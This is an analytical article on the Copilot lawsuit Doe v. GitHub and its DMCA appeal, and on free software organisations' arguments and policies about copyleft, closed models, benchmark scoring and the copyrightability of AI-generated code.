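Butterick and other lawyers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 on behalf of anonymous programmers. Much of the dispute has been about matters that the Rothchilds excluded from their paper. They wrote that they did not address whether Copilot violated free software licences "in ways that do not infringe these copyrights". The programmers chiefly complained that Copilot reproduced their code without the names, notices and licence terms that belonged with it. They did not bring an ordinary claim of copyright infringement.

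They based this on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, or from distributing works knowing that it has been removed, if they have reason to know that this will help or hide an infringement. One practical advantage of the claim was that section 1202 doesn't require registration. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few programmers do. Section 1202 also allows damages of at least $2,500 for each violation. The original complaint estimated that one offending suggestion for each of Copilot's 1.2 million users would come to $9 billion.

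According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in northern California dismissed most of the claims in his first ruling, in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts. The programmers revised their complaint and added examples in which Copilot had returned "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. In June 2024 Tigar also dismissed the DMCA claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* reports that he did so because the programmers had not shown that Copilot could produce identical matches. District courts disagreed about whether section 1202 of the DMCA requires an identical copy, so in September he allowed an immediate appeal on that question.

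A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) wrote the panel's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. The panel first found that, even though verbatim output was rare, the programmers had standing, the right to bring the claim, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

They lost on the meaning of "remove". The panel held that Copilot creates new works that never had the notices, rather than taking notices off an existing copy of a program. In a passage quoted in Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, the court wrote that someone who leaves out this information when making a new work "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". The difference is roughly that between tearing a poet's name off a printed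 page and typing out the poem from memory without the name. Either may infringe the poet's copyright, but only the first removes the name.

Programmers might have saved the claim under Tigar's ruling by finding an exact match, but under Miller's even that is not enough if all they can say is that the notice is missing. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting GitHub's side, acknowledges that programmers can still use close similarity as circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice from a real copy.

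The most obvious place for such a removal is the training set. If GitHub or OpenAI deleted notices from copied files before training on them, they removed information from existing copies. Kuhn mentions a claim by GitHub that it had removed the GPL's text from the training data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 appearances that GitHub reported, but it is the kind of fact needed to support this "input" theory. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider the theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not properly raising it in their complaint. The court said the complaint "just isn't" about training. The subtitle of CCIA's article nonetheless says that the court "saves AI training".

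The ruling divided people who often agree about copyright. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed it. The foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the DMCA created no general right to attribution. Karen Sandler, who runs SFC, told Vaughan-Nichols that it was "very easy to overread this decision", and noted that the court had accepted that generating code may still be infringement. Whether it is would be an ordinary infringement question like those the Rothchilds analysed, and these programmers never asked a court to answer it.

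The appeal covered only the DMCA claim, so the case is not over. Miller lists two other claims in the complaint, both for breach of contract. Duane O'Brien, the director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the claim over open source licences is still before the district court. GitHub and OpenAI can argue that if their use was fair, they needed no licence and so never agreed to one. The programmers can reply that a promise to credit the author is a matter of contract, since US copyright law gives software authors no separate right to credit. If they win that argument, they will still have to show what they lost by not being credited, which won't be easy because they gave their code away.

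## Arguments about copyleft, collective ownership and closed models

A programmer who gives code away can object to Copilot without having a copyright claim or losing money. Three of the FSF's papers, by Kuhn, by Seddon, and by Abramson and Emami, make such objections.

### Copyleft as a means to an end

Kuhn writes that software freedom is the goal and copyleft is only a strategy for reaching it. He therefore judges a new technology by whether it leaves users with more or fewer rights to copy, share, change and reinstall their software.

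By that test, a program that writes code isn't bad in itself. Kuhn imagines a "software freedom utopia", though Copilot met none of its conditions. In it, a public archive would hold every code-writing model, along with the training data and software needed to rebuild it. People could train these models further if they put the new versions and their inputs back in the archive, and all the code the models wrote would be under copyleft.

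Kuhn thinks nearly all copyleft activists would prefer new copyright rules that put the public first. They use copyleft because such a change has never been politically possible, and he expects software and media companies to control copyright legislation indefinitely. Until that changes, he wants activists to be "copyleft maximalists", who claim that copyleft applies to everything copyright covers unless a court or legislature decides otherwise.

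Reda (2021), a former member of the European Parliament who had worked on copyright reform, had already objected to this kind of argument in July 2021. Copyleft exists to undo the control that copyright gives owners, so Reda thought it absurd for its supporters to ask for more of that control. Any new right would also belong to the much larger number of owners who use copyright to prevent sharing. Reda was especially worried about the claim that Copilot's output is a derivative work. If a machine's output could be a work, a record label might train a model on its catalogue, generate every imaginable tune and forbid anyone else to use them. Reda preferred to say that a machine's output has no author and is in the public domain.

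That last step conflates authorship with infringement. A photocopier isn't an author, but a photocopy can still infringe somebody's copyright. Reda accepts that reproducing an excerpt can infringe if the excerpt is original enough, but expects Copilot's snippets to be too short for that. Several readers replied under the article by citing the Quake routine.

Kuhn answers the main objection without mentioning Reda. He agrees that strict copyright law is bad but argues that when free software projects give up some of copyleft's reach, proprietary companies exploit the concession and still claim as much as they can for their own works. Those companies can also fall back on contracts and patents, while copyleft is "the only wedge we have".

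Reda is right that a court can't make a rule for copyleft owners alone. But a rule that lets anyone train on published code would harm free software developers, who publish everything, far more than companies that keep their source code secret. Reda notes that licences could still require people to share their changes by contract, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it.

Kuhn's strategy could make his utopia illegal. If a model is a "work based on" all its training code, whoever shares it must comply with every licence in the training set at once, and some of those licences conflict. For example, nobody can distribute a program that combines code licensed only under version 2 of the GPL with code under version 3. The archive would have to leave out a lot of free software or get permission from its owners.

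Some developers have nonetheless moved towards Kuhn's position. Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, had long used the permissive MIT licence for most of its own code. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the project switched after finding that people had used language models to remove the licence from its code. The GPL places more conditions on people who copy the code, but those conditions wouldn't apply if a court decided that the rewritten version copied nothing protected.

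Kuhn was wrong about how quickly the technology would advance. He wrote that AI "is usually slow-moving", that it was unlikely to replace traditional programming quickly, and that the problem was "not imminent". He did correctly expect Copilot's public release in 2022, and he wanted activists to start work at once. By late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In June 2026, Kuhn's employer, SFC, issued its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, which mention increasing reports of managers ordering programmers to use these tools for all their work, often under threat of dismissal.

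### Seddon on collective ownership

Seddon compares Copilot with companies that make medicines from Indigenous peoples' knowledge of plants, or products from their art. In each case a community builds up know-how that nobody in particular controls, and a company gathers it and sells it back in a new form. Intellectual property law does little for such communities. Seddon, citing the legal scholar James Boyle, notes that it centers on individuals with original ideas. The World Intellectual Property Organization has spent years discussing whether Indigenous peoples should be able to own their traditional knowledge. In 2024 its members adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose when an invention is based on such knowledge, but the treaty doesn't give communities ownership.

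Seddon admits that programmers, unlike Indigenous communities, share no ancestry, land or religion. He also points out that traditional knowledge is usually old enough to be in the public domain, while code on GitHub is still under copyright. The difference in copyright weakens his comparison more than he allows, because programmers already have individual rights that Indigenous communities often lack. Programmers would need a collective right only for something that individual copyright doesn't cover, such as the value a model gets from combining millions of people's code.

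Seddon uses two distinctions from Peter Drahos, a scholar of intellectual property, to work out what collective ownership would mean. A community is inclusive if all of humanity belongs to it and exclusive if membership has conditions. It is positive if its members own the shared resource together and negative if nobody owns it.

| | Negative: nobody owns the commons | Positive: members own it together |
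|---|---|---|
| **Inclusive: all humanity** | Anyone may take items from it, but not the whole | Everyone in the world has a stake |
| **Exclusive: members only** | Only members may take items, and not the whole | Only members have a stake |

Seddon can't find a sensible rule for who would belong to an exclusive community, although that kind of community seems the natural fit because nearly all the code on GitHub has an owner. Its members might include everyone who has published code there, people who have only reported a bug, or even anyone who once ran a program that prints "Hello world". A guild of programmers with collective property would also be hard to reconcile with a movement that wants everyone to be free to use software.

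A negative community avoids these problems but gives less protection. Drahos warns that when technology makes new kinds of taking possible, the commons can become "a hunting ground for the economically strong and the technologically capable". GitHub could reply that it has taken nothing away, since all the code is still there under the same licences. Seddon compares this to lighting one candle from another, which doesn't dim the first.

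He answers that knowledge can spread like this but economic power can't, because being economically strong means being stronger than somebody else. People who shared code to help other programmers, and meant it as a gift to humanity rather than to "a fortunate few", may find that they have mostly helped Microsoft, which was already rich.

This explains the resentment well, but it doesn't show that Microsoft did anything wrong. Free software licences deliberately let anyone use a program for any purpose, and large companies made money from Linux long before Copilot. The complaint that Microsoft gave nothing back applies mainly to copyleft code, whose authors did ask for something in return, while the complaint that rich companies benefit at all applies to free software generally. A comment under Reda's article by a programmer called eevee shows the difficulty. Eevee would "honestly prefer"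 machine learning to be fair use, but objects that GitHub took code licensed to prevent commercial exploitation, even though the GPL permits commercial use.

Seddon does not propose a new right. He argues that if GitHub's users won a collective claim over code, ethnic groups would have a better case for similar claims over their cultures, and each new right would take something out of the public domain. Unlike copyright, a collective right might never expire. He wants people who favour weaker copyright to notice this before they "drift into such an outcome by accident".

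His point about economic power doesn't depend on any such right, and it has become more common. In November 2026, the FSF published *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?* (O'Brien, 2026), about companies that build proprietary language models with technology that the activist Aaron Swartz helped to create and share. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk by Richard Fontana, one of the lawyers who drafted version 3 of the GPL. Fontana described repeated crises in which companies exploited loopholes in open source, and argued that its defenders need to look beyond licences.

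### Abramson and Emami on closed models

Abramson and Emami object that outsiders could send requests to OpenAI's models but couldn't inspect them, which made it hard for researchers to find out why a model failed or whether its training data included the test questions. They cite a case in which a programmer asked Copilot for code that would optionally compress a file, and it wrote code that always compressed it. They also think Copilot is a poor partner because it continues from whatever the programmer has typed without questioning it. They would prefer a tool that finds real examples of code and links to their sources.

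Their main evidence comes from tests of common sense in English called Winograd schemas, which a reader can solve only by knowing something about the world. In one, the model has to choose "Frank" or "Tom" to fill the gap in "Frank was upset with Tom because the toaster ___ had bought from him didn't work". People choose Frank because buyers get upset about faulty toasters.

Abramson and Emami gave these puzzles to masked language models, which learn by guessing hidden words and can use the text on both sides of each one. GPT models use only the text that comes before. The obvious way to score a masked model is to hide the name and compare the probabilities of "Frank" and "Tom". Abramson and Emami instead used a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which other researchers had developed. The model scores each complete sentence by hiding every word in turn and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities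 it gives to the right words:

PLL(sentence) = Σ log P(word *i* | all the other words)

The model's answer is the sentence with the higher total. The other words help because the name affects how well they fit. "Upset" is easier to guess if Frank bought the toaster from Tom than if Tom bought it from Frank.

With this method, a public model called ALBERT scored 81.05% on the Winograd set and 76.71% on Winogrande, a much larger set of similar puzzles. Guessing would give 50%. ALBERT has a little over 200 million parameters. GPT-3, which has 175 billion, had scored 88.3% and 70.2% without any worked examples. Abramson and Emami discount GPT-3's higher Winograd score because OpenAI had admitted that some of the puzzles were in the training data. But OpenAI also found that removing the suspect puzzles lowered the score by only 2.6%, so GPT-3 probably still did better on that set. ALBERT's lead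 on Winogrande is more impressive, although the two teams used different parts of the set.

Neither result is much evidence about programming. ALBERT can compare two sentences, but it isn't suited to writing code. The Codex paper had a more relevant comparison, which Abramson and Emami don't mention. GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, solved about 11% of a set of programming problems, while Codex solved 28.8%. ALBERT is also an odd example of what free software can do without big companies, since Google helped to make it.

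Abramson and Emami think the 28.8% result is less impressive than it looks, partly because they misdescribe it. They write that it measures the chance of passing "a single, arbitrary unit test", meaning one automatic check of what a program does. Chen and colleagues actually wrote an average of 7.7 tests for each problem and counted an answer as correct only if it passed all of them. The metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. To estimate it, they generated *n* answers to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged this formula over all the problems:

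pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 20 out of 200 answers are correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. The 28.8% is pass@1, so repeated attempts don't raise it. Abramson and Emami are more convincing when they point out that OpenAI had tuned the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, and that passing some tests doesn't prove a program correct. In 2023, other researchers wrote many more tests for the same problems and found that models' scores fell.

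Abramson and Emami predicted that the best alternatives to Copilot would probably come from free software, and they expected small models to lead the way. This hasn't happened. The best coding models in late 2026 are proprietary, enormous compared with ALBERT, and descended from the left-to-right design that Abramson and Emami called a "sunk-cost fallacy". The best models that anyone can download are some months behind and are also large.

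The white papers were right about the harm closed models could do to science. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within days, which would have left researchers unable to repeat their published experiments. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them through a special programme. They could have kept using a free model without OpenAI's permission.

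### What the free software organisations did next

In 2022, a Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) committee began studying what Copilot meant for copyleft. After finding that the public couldn't rebuild any existing system, it instead described an ideal one in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024). In that system, all the software, the model and the training data would be free, which the committee called "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout" (FOSS is free and open source software). The system would also notify users when it was repeating training code and help them add the right notices.

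SFC's statement describes something close to Kuhn's utopia, although it doesn't cite him. It says people would use the system to write free software and "never for proprietary software". A licence with that condition would not be free under the FSF's definition, which requires that users can run a program for any purpose. The FSF applied the same principle in 2026 to "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are* reports that the FSF called them nonfree and unethical. SFC avoids the conflict by presenting its statement as an aspiration.

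Software Freedom Conservancy's 2026 recommendations are more practical. The organization traces its work on the subject to Kuhn's essay, in which he advised anyone worried about infringement to avoid Copilot. It now accepts even proprietary tools as "an appropriate strategic compromise" where they can greatly speed up work on free software, while supporting people who refuse to use them. It asks contributors to disclose which system they used and how, and to keep records of their prompts.

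The change fits Kuhn's view that copyleft and other tactics are only means to an end, but some supporters were unhappy. One critic on Software Freedom Conservancy's social media server said that these tools take the means of production away from developers and give them to the owners of models. Kuhn told another critic that he had learned to "use the tools of the oppressor against the oppressor". However, a programmer who relies on a proprietary model to maintain a free program may be unable to maintain it if the company withdraws the model.

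The FSF has focused on whether users control the model. On a GNU mailing list in 2023, Stallman considered whether models are data or something like compiled code, a question close to the one Fitzpatrick tried to answer. He tentatively concluded that the distinction doesn't much matter. In his view, a model helps control what a system does, so its makers ought to release it under a free licence.

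The FSF went further in March 2026, after learning that Anthropic's training data apparently included a biography of Stallman whose copyright the FSF holds. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF urged Anthropic to give users the complete training data, the model and the source code. The headline overstates the threat, which was conditional. The FSF said that if it joined a case like Bartz and found a violation, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". This is Kuhn's strategy of using copyright to get freedom, but the FSF has little leverage because the judge in Bartz had already found the training to be fair use and the book's licence lets anyone copy it for free.

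### Whether generated code can carry a copyleft licence

Both Kuhn's utopia and SFC's current advice assume that people can put generated code under copyleft. In August 2026, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which is separate from the FSF, published *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, which explains why that may be impossible. In the US and most of Europe, only a human can be an author. If a model writes a whole program from a prompt, nobody owns the copyright, so nobody can require other people to follow the GPL. A company could take the program, change it and keep its own version secret.

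Writing a detailed prompt doesn't normally make the user the output's author. FSFE compares this with a US case in which a charity gave a sculptor detailed instructions. The courts treated the instructions as ideas and the sculptor as the author. Repeated prompting doesn't usually help either, because the user is choosing between results rather than controlling how the model produces them. A Munich court has been a little more open to the idea that successive prompts could express someone's personality, although it rejected the claim in that case, which was about three logos.

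Programmers can still own the parts they write. If they give a model their own code to correct, they keep their rights in whatever remains recognisable. They may also own the way they select and arrange generated pieces. The US Copyright Office took this view of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. It decided that the author owned the text and the arrangement but not the individual images, which she had made with an image generator. By analogy, a programmer who designs a large application and lets a model write many of its functions could license the whole application under the GPL, but other people could probably copy a purely generated function and ignore the licence.

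The law varies by country. The UK and Ireland treat the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, though UK courts haven't tested this rule on language models. Ukraine has created a separate right for computer-generated works. For most places, however, FSFE reaches the same conclusion Reda did in 2021, that machine output is in the public domain. Reda called this good news for the open movement. Anyone can reuse public domain code, but copyleft can't stop them from making it proprietary. FSFE also notes that generated code can still infringe an older copyright, so a programmer could be liable for copying one part of a program and have no rights over the rest.

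The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC)'s advice to "Copyleft Everything" is less safe than it sounds. SFC says that "nothing stops you" from using a copyleft licence for generated work. Anyone can add the text of the GPL to a file, but the licence may have no effect if the file has no human author. SFC is more persuasive about patches. When a programmer asks a model to change a program under the GPL, the result usually contains or depends on code that people wrote, and their copyright still applies.

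A project can't tell which parts of its code a licence covers unless it knows who or what wrote them. FSFE therefore endorses SFC's call for full disclosure and suggests that developers also document their own contribution. Free software projects have not agreed on how strict to be. GCC, the GNU project's compiler, decided in July 2026 to refuse generated code substantial enough for copyright to matter, according to *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026). It makes an exception for tests, and its maintainers may accept trivial changes if contributors label them. Debian, which distributes a free operating system, voted the following month to allow AI-assisted contributions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* that Debian encourages contributors to say when they have used a model but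 doesn't require them to.
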